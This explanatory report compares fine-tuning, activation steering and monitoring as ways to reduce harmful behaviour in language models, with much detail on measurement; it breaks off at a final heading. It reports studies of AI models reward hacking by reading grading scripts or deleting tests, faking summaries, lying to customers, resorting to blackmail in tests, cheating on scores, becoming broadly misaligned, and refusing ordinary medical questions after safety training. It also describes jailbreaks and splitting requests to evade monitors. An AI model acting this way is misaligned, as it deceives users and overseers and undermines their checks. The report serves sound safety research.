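# Fine-tuning, activation steering and monitoring compared as ways to reduce harmful behaviour in AI models

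## What each of the three methods changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a score for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Chat assistants work this way, and so do agents, which are models that run commands and edit files over many steps. Their failures come from the same computation as their good answers, so a model also writes dangerous medical advice one piece at a time.

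A mitigation is any change to a model or its surroundings that aims to reduce a harmful behaviour or its effects. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, but not the model itself. Monitoring adds a separate system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and flags suspected harm, without changing anything inside the model.

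Large developers already rely on fine-tuning and monitoring. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists five current safeguards: fine-tuning, monitoring, filtering of training data, access control and testing before release. Activation steering is less established. It is not among the five, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, places interventions guided by a model's internals among research directions.

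### From tokens to output

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Researchers still describe the next steps as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this stream as the model's "information highway". Each layer calculates something from the current numbers and adds the result back to them.

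A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. If a prompt mentions that a patient is allergic to penicillin and later reads "do not give her", attention makes the information about penicillin available at the word "her", where the model predicts the next word. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's numbers separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. After the last layer, a final step converts the numbers at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and samples the next token from them.

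Because each layer only adds, the state after the last layer *L* is a plain sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, it reads

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where *h*₀ is the embedding and *a*ₖ and *m*ₖ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer *k* contribute. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that does not matter here.)

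The weights are the numbers that define these calculations. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every prompt. The activations (every *h*, *a* and *m* in the formula) are the numbers that the calculations produce for a particular text. They differ from token to token and exist only during the run.

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so one can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some concepts correspond to a direction in this space. Steering adds more of that direction to the activations, which pushes the model's output towards the concept. Probes, which are small classifiers that often serve as monitors that need little compute, measure how far the activations lie along the direction, which shows roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues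 think there is good evidence that some concepts behave like this but weak evidence that all do. They also warn that a direction which controls refusal, for example, may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, so a steering vector or a probe may capture only part of a behaviour.

### Where each method acts

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for patients, and staff discover that it sometimes tells people who missed a dose of their medicine to take a double dose next time. (The case is invented.)

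To correct the fault by fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of correct answers to missed-dose questions, or designs a reward that scores the chatbot's own answers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until good answers become more probable. The chatbot then uses the new weights for every prompt, including prompts about billing, sleep or a child's fever that nobody considered during training. This broad effect is both the main attraction of fine-tuning and its main hazard, since one round of training may correct the chatbot in situations the examples didn't cover but may also worsen its answers to unrelated questions.

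To steer a model, the developer adds a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space, to the residual stream at a chosen layer each time the model produces a token. The later layers then compute from the altered activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of another medical chatbot, which tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital but gives way when the user objects that it is probably stress. To counter this, the developer writes pairs of statements, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it to please the user. The developer then records the activations for each statement and uses the average difference within the pairs as the vector. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model runs exactly as it did before once the vector is removed.

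A monitor runs alongside this path and may read the user's prompt, the answer, the conversation so far, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or the activations. It reduces harm only if its flags lead to a response. The Frontier Model Forum lists the common responses: block or modify the answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, escalate to the police. In the clinic, a monitor could hold every suspicious reply about doses until a pharmacist has looked at it.

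A monitor's effect depends on when it runs. One that reads an answer as the model writes it can stop the answer halfway, while one that reads logs overnight can only help later users. Timing matters even more with agents, because their output includes actions, such as deleting a file, that can't be undone by blocking a message.

### Misuse by a user, misbehaviour by the model

Harmful behaviour can be misuse, where a user wants something harmful and the model supplies it, or misbehaviour, where the user asks for something ordinary and the model does harm anyway, as the clinic's chatbot does. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction in its tests of agents from six companies. It separates "harmful compliance", where the request itself is harmful, from "agentic misalignment", where the model pursues motivations of its own.

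Misuse leaves evidence in the prompt that a monitor can use, but users adapt. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or framing a request so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. Users can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, so that the whole project isn't visible to the model or to a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. A developer who keeps logs can look for the pattern afterwards, but this takes away some of users' privacy.

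This comparison assumes that the developer runs the model. If the weights are public, users can run the model without the monitor or the steering vector, so only the changes made by training remain. Those changes may not last either, because a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Misbehaviour can follow a harmless prompt. A patient who asks about a missed dose gives a prompt filter nothing to catch, and a harmful answer may look sensible to anyone who is not a pharmacist. A monitor for this kind of harm needs expert knowledge, or access to the model's reasoning, actions or activations. Fine-tuning seems a more natural fit because it targets the tendency itself, provided the developer can write a training signal that captures what is wrong. That condition matters because a flawed signal can teach the model to exploit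 the flaw. Steering has had some success with both kinds of harm. Barez and colleagues cite work in which it reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the facts, and work in which it blocked certain jailbreaks.

### Two behaviours that serve as test cases

Much of the research on mitigations uses as its example either emergent misalignment or reward hacking, two kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can provoke on demand and count before and after a fix.

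Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers, such as that humans should be enslaved by AI, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. Models that other researchers trained on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues reproduce one example of bad medical training data, a wrong answer to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product.

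The same experiments show that susceptibility to misuse and broad misalignment can occur separately. The model trained on insecure code was broadly misaligned but still refused most openly harmful requests. Models that the team had trained to comply with such requests did so, but did not show the broad misalignment. A developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the first model's misalignment.

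Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small office tasks, including one to summarise an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?* that the familiar versions in coding are deleting the tests or writing code that handles only the inputs the tests use.

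How common the behaviour is depends heavily on the model and the task. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gui deliberately chose hard programming problems and a partly different set of models, and found that nearly every model tried to extract the answer instead of working it out. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so a low rate on moderate tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones.

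### Yardsticks

Fine-tuning has a high one-off **cost** because it takes data, computing power and access to the training software, but afterwards the model costs no more to run than before. A monitor adds a cost for every token it reads. This cost is highest when the monitor is itself a large language model and small when it is a probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed. A steering vector is cheap to build and adds almost nothing per token. However, some one-off costs recur with each new version of a model. Developers generally have to retrain probes, and a steering vector has the same weakness because it depends on the activations of one particular set of weights.

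**Reliability** is the share of harmful cases that a mitigation prevents, over the whole range of inputs the model will receive. Two rates describe a monitor's reliability. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose the clinic's chatbot answers 1,000 missed-dose questions and 120 of the answers are dangerous. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% holds back 108 of the dangerous answers, lets 12 through to patients, and sends the pharmacist about 18 harmless answers as well. The usual worry about steering is that it won't work across the whole range of inputs. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often lose their effect on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to create them, and they recommend steering as a complement to other changes.

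**Side effects** are a mitigation's effects on anything other than the harmful behaviour it targets. Fine-tuning for safety can make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. A steering vector can disrupt answers on unrelated subjects, and a monitor can delay or block good answers.

**Reversibility** is useful when a developer wants to withdraw a fix that turns out badly. This is trivial for a steering vector or a monitor, but for fine-tuning it requires having kept the old weights. Reversibility is also a risk, because a fix can be undone by accident or by someone else. For example, later fine-tuning on a harmless task can sometimes bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

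### Removal, residual behaviour and displacement

Suppose the clinic's developer applies a fix, asks the chatbot the same plain questions as before, and finds no dangerous answers. At least three things could explain this result. The rates below, again invented, are the share of dangerous answers.

| Questions | Before the fix | Removal | Residual behaviour | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed doses, asked plainly (the developer's test) | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
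| Missed doses, asked in a nurse's form | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Side effects of a medicine | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Removal means that the harmful behaviour no longer occurs anywhere it used to. Residual behaviour is harmful behaviour that remains after a fix, in contexts the tests did not cover. For example, the chatbot improves for patients who write in plain sentences but hardly at all for nurses who fill in a form. Displacement means that the fix increases harmful behaviour somewhere else. For example, the chatbot stops recommending double doses but starts telling people with side effects to stop taking their medicine altogether.

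The top row shows the developer's own test, where the rate is 0% in every case. Recognising displacement also requires a measurement from before the fix. If the chatbot had already been giving bad advice on side effects 9% of the time, this would be an old fault that the fix did not affect, and it would call for a different response.

Steering and monitoring cannot remove harmful behaviour in the strict sense, because the weights that produced the bad advice are still there. Without the vector or the monitor, the rate goes back to 12%. Fine-tuning could remove the behaviour, but often seems not to. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which safety training acted as a "wrapper" that suppressed a capability without erasing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three fixes for emergent misalignment. The treated models showed little or no misalignment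 on the standard questions, but with all three fixes it came back when a prompt contained cues from the training.

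## Defining the behaviour and measuring it before the fix

The clinic's table used an assumed rate of 12% for the chatbot's dangerous answers. To measure this rate, the developer has to decide what counts as dangerous, which questions to ask, what to count and who judges the answers. Each choice can change the result more than many fixes do. It is best to make these choices before designing the fix, when nobody yet knows which ones would make it look good.

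### A definition that two judges would apply alike

"Gives bad medical advice" is a poor definition for the clinic because pharmacists would disagree about whether it covers an answer that gives the right dose but no warning about side effects. "Tells the patient to take more than one prescribed dose at once" leaves less room for disagreement.

A good definition also makes clear which borderline cases count. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives one for coding agents. An edit is a hack if it recognises particular test inputs and returns stored answers, keeps hidden state so that the same call gives different results, inspects the tests to decide what to return, or alters the tests. An honest attempt at a solution is not a hack, even if it is wrong.

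Disagreements tend to involve such borderline cases. For *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labelled 305 coding runs without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 97% of them. Five of the nine disagreements were about edits to the test file, which the annotator did not consider shortcuts. Benchmarks also differ on whether a failed attempt or an abandoned exploit counts as reward hacking, according to *BenchShield* (2026), so two teams can report different rates for the same runs without either making a mistake.

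Broad behaviours are harder to define. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits emergent misalignment into eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, each with its own scoring guide and roughly 400 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours accounted for it, so a developer who saw only the overall rate could try to fix the wrong behaviour.

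The wording of a judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful behaviour even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model score the same answers under twelve differently worded instructions that shared a definition of harm. The harmful rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Superficial rewording, such as a different description of the judge's expertise, changed it by up to 20.1 points. The rate for GPT-4.1 changed by only 2.1 points, and across models the scores for answers about copyrighted text were by far the most sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording was right. But a developer who changes the judge or its instructions between the "before" and "after" measurements may mistake the effect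 of that change for an effect of the fix.

### Which questions to ask

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that reads text and images, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. LoRA's "rank" sets how many weights it adds. A judge then scored the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 (no misalignment) to 100.

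At rank 8, the lowest rank tested, the model scored 1.19 on text questions and 39.12 on questions with images. The original model had scored 1.37 on the image questions. A developer who tested only text would have concluded that the training had done no harm. At rank 128, the model scored 41.19 on text questions and 70.71 on image questions, a gap that was proportionally smaller but still large.

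The images may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contained different questions. The image questions also resembled the training data more closely, since every training example included a photograph. A smaller concern is that the rank 8 figure and its margin of error are identical to those the paper gives for a different model trained on 10% harmful data. One may be a copying error, but the gap at rank 128 doesn't depend on it.

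### Replies, conversations and runs

If 3% of the clinic chatbot's replies are dangerous and a conversation has five replies, about 14% of conversations contain a dangerous one, assuming the errors are independent. Both numbers are correct, but for an agent the whole run is usually the better unit, because deleting one database is enough to make the run harmful.

Reports sometimes mix units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

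Gulati and Raval also sampled several answers, three per question, and kept only the one with the worst score. This gave the 70.71 above, while the average over all three answers was 55.23. The worst score suits behaviour where a single bad answer does serious damage, and the average is closer to what a typical user sees. The worst score rises with the number of answers sampled, so worst-case results are comparable only when that number is the same. If each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, 27% of questions produce at least one harmful answer when three answers are sampled, and 65% do when ten are.

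The developer must also decide which answers to leave out. Studies of emergent misalignment usually exclude incoherent text, which a judge can mistake for harm. In one experiment in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), 918 of a model's 1,200 answers were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. Those 54 are 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. The choice of denominator matters more when a fix damages the text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), pushing a model's activations too hard lowered the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned, but only because few answers were still coherent. Refusals cause a similar problem, since a chatbot that refuses every question about doses gives no dangerous answers but is useless. Reporting the coherent share and the refusal rate next to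 the harmful rate makes both problems visible.

### Checking the judge against people

A judge makes the same two kinds of error as a monitor, so it also has a detection rate and a false positive rate. To estimate them, the developer has people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts.

Many papers summarise the comparison in one number, F1. It combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

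$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) had a precision of 93.0% and a detection rate of 85.1% when checked on 320 answers, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Meek and colleagues report an F1 of 0.784 for their judge. With that score, the judge could have missed about 22% of the hacks and been wrong in about 22% of its flags, or it could have caught every hack and been wrong in 36% of its flags. Its count of hacks may be about right in the first case but would be far too high in the second. Their F1 also applies to sentence-length pieces of a run, while their headline hack rates count whole runs.

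It is more useful to know the two error rates separately, because they allow a correction. With a detection rate *d*, a false positive rate *f* and a true harmful rate *θ*, the judge will on average report

$$m = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{m - f}{d - f}$$

If the clinic's judge has *d* = 90% and *f* = 2%, the true rate of 12% before the fix is measured as 12.6%, which is close enough. After a perfect fix, the measured rate is still 2%, all of it false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for *d* and *f*, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. This requires a fair amount of human labelling. In one of the paper's examples, with a weak judge (*d* = 90%, *f* = 30%), it took about 200 labelled cases to get an interval narrower than ten points. The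 correction also becomes unstable as *d* approaches *f* (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

A fix may change the style of the model's answers, and so change the errors the judge makes, so people should label samples from both the unfixed and the fixed model. Once flags are rare, the pharmacist can read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to look for any the judge missed.

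### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the fixed chatbot gives 800 answers and none is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that gives this outcome at least a 5% chance is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 800 answers, this 95% upper bound is about 0.375%. At that rate, a service that answers 100,000 such questions a year would give about 375 dangerous answers.

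Ruling out lower rates of harmful behaviour takes many more samples. Kaur calculates that a test that finds no harmful answers needs 299 samples to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. If the judge misses some harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate rises. With a judge that detects 85% of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.44% after 800 answers with no harm detected.

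The rule requires that the tester fix *n* in advance and that future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones, as *Bellman Language Models* (2026) notes in using it for a different purpose. The second condition is hard to guarantee for a public chatbot. When a tester cannot collect 30,000 samples, the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) can estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. This method also assumes that future queries resemble past ones.

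Many tests use too few independent questions. A common test of emergent misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues also used, asks each of eight questions 100 times, which gives 800 answers but covers only eight situations. If one question in a hundred reliably triggers a dangerous answer, eight randomly chosen questions will include no such question 92% of the time, however often the tester repeats them. With 800 different questions, the chance of including none is about 0.03%.

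Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters. With *m* answers per question and a correlation *ρ* between answers to the same question, the test is worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent samples. For eight questions with 100 clean answers each:

| Correlation *ρ* | Worth about | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 samples | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 400 samples | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 73 samples | 4% |
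| 1 | 8 samples | 31% |

These bounds are approximate, and *ρ* can't be estimated from a clean result because all the answers are the same. The unfixed model's answers at least give a first estimate. More elaborate corrections don't solve the problem either, because they need about 50 clusters to work well, according to *GYROval* (2026). It is better to sample many questions a few times each. Paraphrases of one question also form a cluster.

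Meek and colleagues faced the same limits with long agent runs, which took hours each. They ran 30 tasks twice, and some steering settings produced no hacks in the 60 runs, compared with a 27% hack rate for the unsteered model. The 90% interval for those settings extends to 4%, even when the two runs of each task are treated as independent. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, but 60 runs are too few to show that the hacking has stopped.

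### Test sets to lock away

Developers usually try several versions of a fix and keep the one that tests best, so its score overstates how well it works. If 20 versions all still fail 5% of the time and the developer tests each on 60 independent cases, there is about a 61% chance that at least one version will pass every case. Fine-tuning adds another risk, because test questions can end up in the training data and the model then learns those specific questions.

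Researchers should set some questions aside before designing the fix and use them only for the final measurement. Meek and colleagues built their steering vectors from 24 tasks, chose settings on another 8 and reserved 30 for testing. But they reported results for 20 steering settings on those 30 tasks, so anyone who picks the best of the 20 needs new tasks to estimate how often the behaviour occurs with that setting. The split should be by question or topic, because a paraphrase of a training question adds little as a test.

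The reserved sets also need variety, since cues from training can bring misalignment back. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt asking for answers in a coding format raised the rate of misalignment from almost zero to 22.3%. The clinic should therefore reserve some questions in the nurses' form, some about side effects and some with photographs if patients can send them.

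Evaluators must run the unfixed model on all of these sets, including those where nobody expects trouble. This baseline separates displacement from faults the model already had. It also exposes any set on which the behaviour never occurred, where a clean result after the fix is not evidence that the fix worked. Domingues and colleagues compare each model before and after fine-tuning on identical items for the same reason. Someone other than the fix's designer should run the reserved sets and keep the answers sealed until the final test. The raw answers are worth storing along with the scores, so that if the judge turns out to be faulty, a better one can rescore both models.

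## Fine-tuning the behaviour away

Training can be quick once the clinic's developer has tested the original chatbot and set the test questions aside. The developer collects examples of the wanted answers, mixes in ordinary material to protect the chatbot's other abilities, trains on the mixture and repeats the tests. Most of the work goes into the examples, because the chatbot learns whatever they have in common. If every example tells a patient to skip the missed dose, the chatbot may give the same advice for medicines that patients should still take late.

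### Building the training set

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that automates the whole procedure. The agent starts from one example of the unwanted behaviour and hypothesises which feature of the prompt caused it. It then varies the topic or structure to find other prompts that make the model fail. For each hypothesis it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones that look similar. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses give roughly 2,200 prompts.

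The harmless prompts keep the model from learning too broad a rule. To reduce sycophancy, A3 generated some conversations in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer and others in which the user rightly corrects a mistake. A model that had learned only to keep its original answer would fail on the second group.

A3 also mixes in general questions paired with the original model's answers, which help preserve the model's old behaviour on unrelated subjects. It then trains the model up to 30 times, adjusting the mixture and training settings after each attempt. It holds out about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to differ from the rest, for a final test.

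After the fix, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was sycophantic 5.3% of the time on that final test. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, its rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the gap between 5.3% and 42% is a good reason not to rely on test questions from the same generator as the training data.

### What the model learns from

A3 uses supervised fine-tuning, the simplest option. The developer supplies a prompt *x* and a wanted answer *y*, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

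$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the model already expected adds almost nothing to the loss, so training mostly changes what the model found surprising.

Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The clinic could pair a correct answer with the chatbot's own advice to double the dose. This discourages the worse answer directly, whereas supervised examples do so only indirectly. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

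In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write example answers, which helps with long agent runs. But the model must already behave well some of the time, or there is nothing to reward. The score must also be hard to game, and using a monitor's verdict as the score adds other risks.

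Direct comparisons are scarce. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents that had a business reason to lie, for example about a refund they owed a customer. One model lied in 21% of cases at first, in 17–18% after training towards honesty and in 23–25% after training towards the business's interests. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning made no clear difference, although fifty may be too few.

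All three kinds of training can use LoRA, the cheap method that Gulati and Raval used. Its added weights form two thin matrices, whose product corrects the original weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training less than 1% of a model's parameters often gives large gains on a task, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The developer can also store the correction as a separate file and remove it if it turns out badly.

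### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes clean examples are too expensive. Suppose the clinic wants its chatbot to learn a friendly style from 10,000 old chat logs, but some of the staff in those logs told patients to double their doses. Inoculation prompting allows the developer to train on the logs as they are:

1. Write several short instructions that ask for the bad behaviour, such as "Tell patients to double the next dose."
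2. Try them on the untrained model and keep the one that produces the behaviour most often.
3. Add this instruction to the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and fine-tune.
4. Leave the instruction out when the chatbot goes into service.

This probably works because the model, with the instruction in the prompt, already gives the bad advice a high probability, so the advice adds little to the loss and training does little to change the model's default behaviour. The friendly style is still improbable, so the model learns it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals.

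The same team greatly reduced emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow datasets, one of them insecure code. However, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so a developer has to decide whether the problem is the broad misalignment or the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated by storing the expected test result. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though it had never seen an honest solution. Their rule for choosing an instruction (step 2 above) is useful but imperfect. In four experiments, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it worked in training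 was between 0.57 and 0.90. But in a test on sycophancy, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond". Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from production reinforcement learning in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. The paper also lists drawbacks. The technique can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones, and in reinforcement learning the instruction can lead the model to explore bad strategies. The model can also still show the behaviour when certain cues appear, which the next section covers. The technique fails when no instruction produces the behaviour, for example because the model refuses to write hate speech even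 when told to.

An alternative to inoculation prompting replaces the instruction with a LoRA adapter. The developer first trains one adapter on the bad behaviour alone, then freezes it and trains a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached. The developer deploys the model with only the second adapter. Across nine experiments, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, including ones that no prompt could produce, but the models learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. The results are too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are overall.

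### Automated alignment researchers

A3 chooses the data and settings but always uses the same basic training method. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents choose the method as well (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a search lasted up to 48 hours. A monitor read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

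A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if any benchmark did not improve. The table gives the best result for each failure and the relative size of a larger model on which the researchers repeated the training.

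| Failure | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violations | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

The gains carried over to the larger models and, for all ten failures, to a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also ran audits of one, three and five turns with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge scores the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. The fixed models did better in almost every audit, but by varying amounts. In three-turn audits, the best method against prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method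 against deception had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but it lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, the model got worse (−11.9%).

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The first figure averages the best method from several searches, while the second averages the proposals of six researchers. When the best methods are compared, Anthropic puts the agents only 20% ahead. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of about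 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. For these reasons Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. Still, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

A follow-up experiment on sycophancy shows how much the training signal matters. Supervised fine-tuning alone closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data the agents used. Adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7%. In this method, a frozen copy of the model is given a question without the user's opinion, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's probabilities when the opinion is included. The unrestricted search, which also used steering to improve the copy's answers, reached 26.4%.

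In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Fine-tuning on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the search had optimised for results on the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, and both figures cover only the ten failures.

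Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating. A more serious limit is that the approach needs a benchmark, so it cannot help with failures nobody has learned to measure. The researchers also did not test whether the gains persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

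### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out poor examples. The developer then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the target model on the remaining examples, so it learns to apply the rules without seeing them. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning.

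*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied this method to six small models, which still gave unsafe answers, often after apparently sensible reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers also had activations closer to those of the original model. Training seems to have made the old behaviour less likely without replacing it.

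The researchers used this pattern to pick whichever of eight answers was least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks. It also lowered maths scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%, and each reply took eight times as much computation to generate.

Even a good fine-tuning method works poorly if the training examples come from the wrong situations. Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in agent tests. Anthropic traced the models' misbehaviour in these tests largely to a gap in their safety training, where the vast majority of examples were chat conversations without tool use. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on these tests, and examples combined with explanations of principles worked better than examples alone. Anthropic still regards the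 problem as unsolved, and a perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the models recognise the tests.

### Refusing harmless requests

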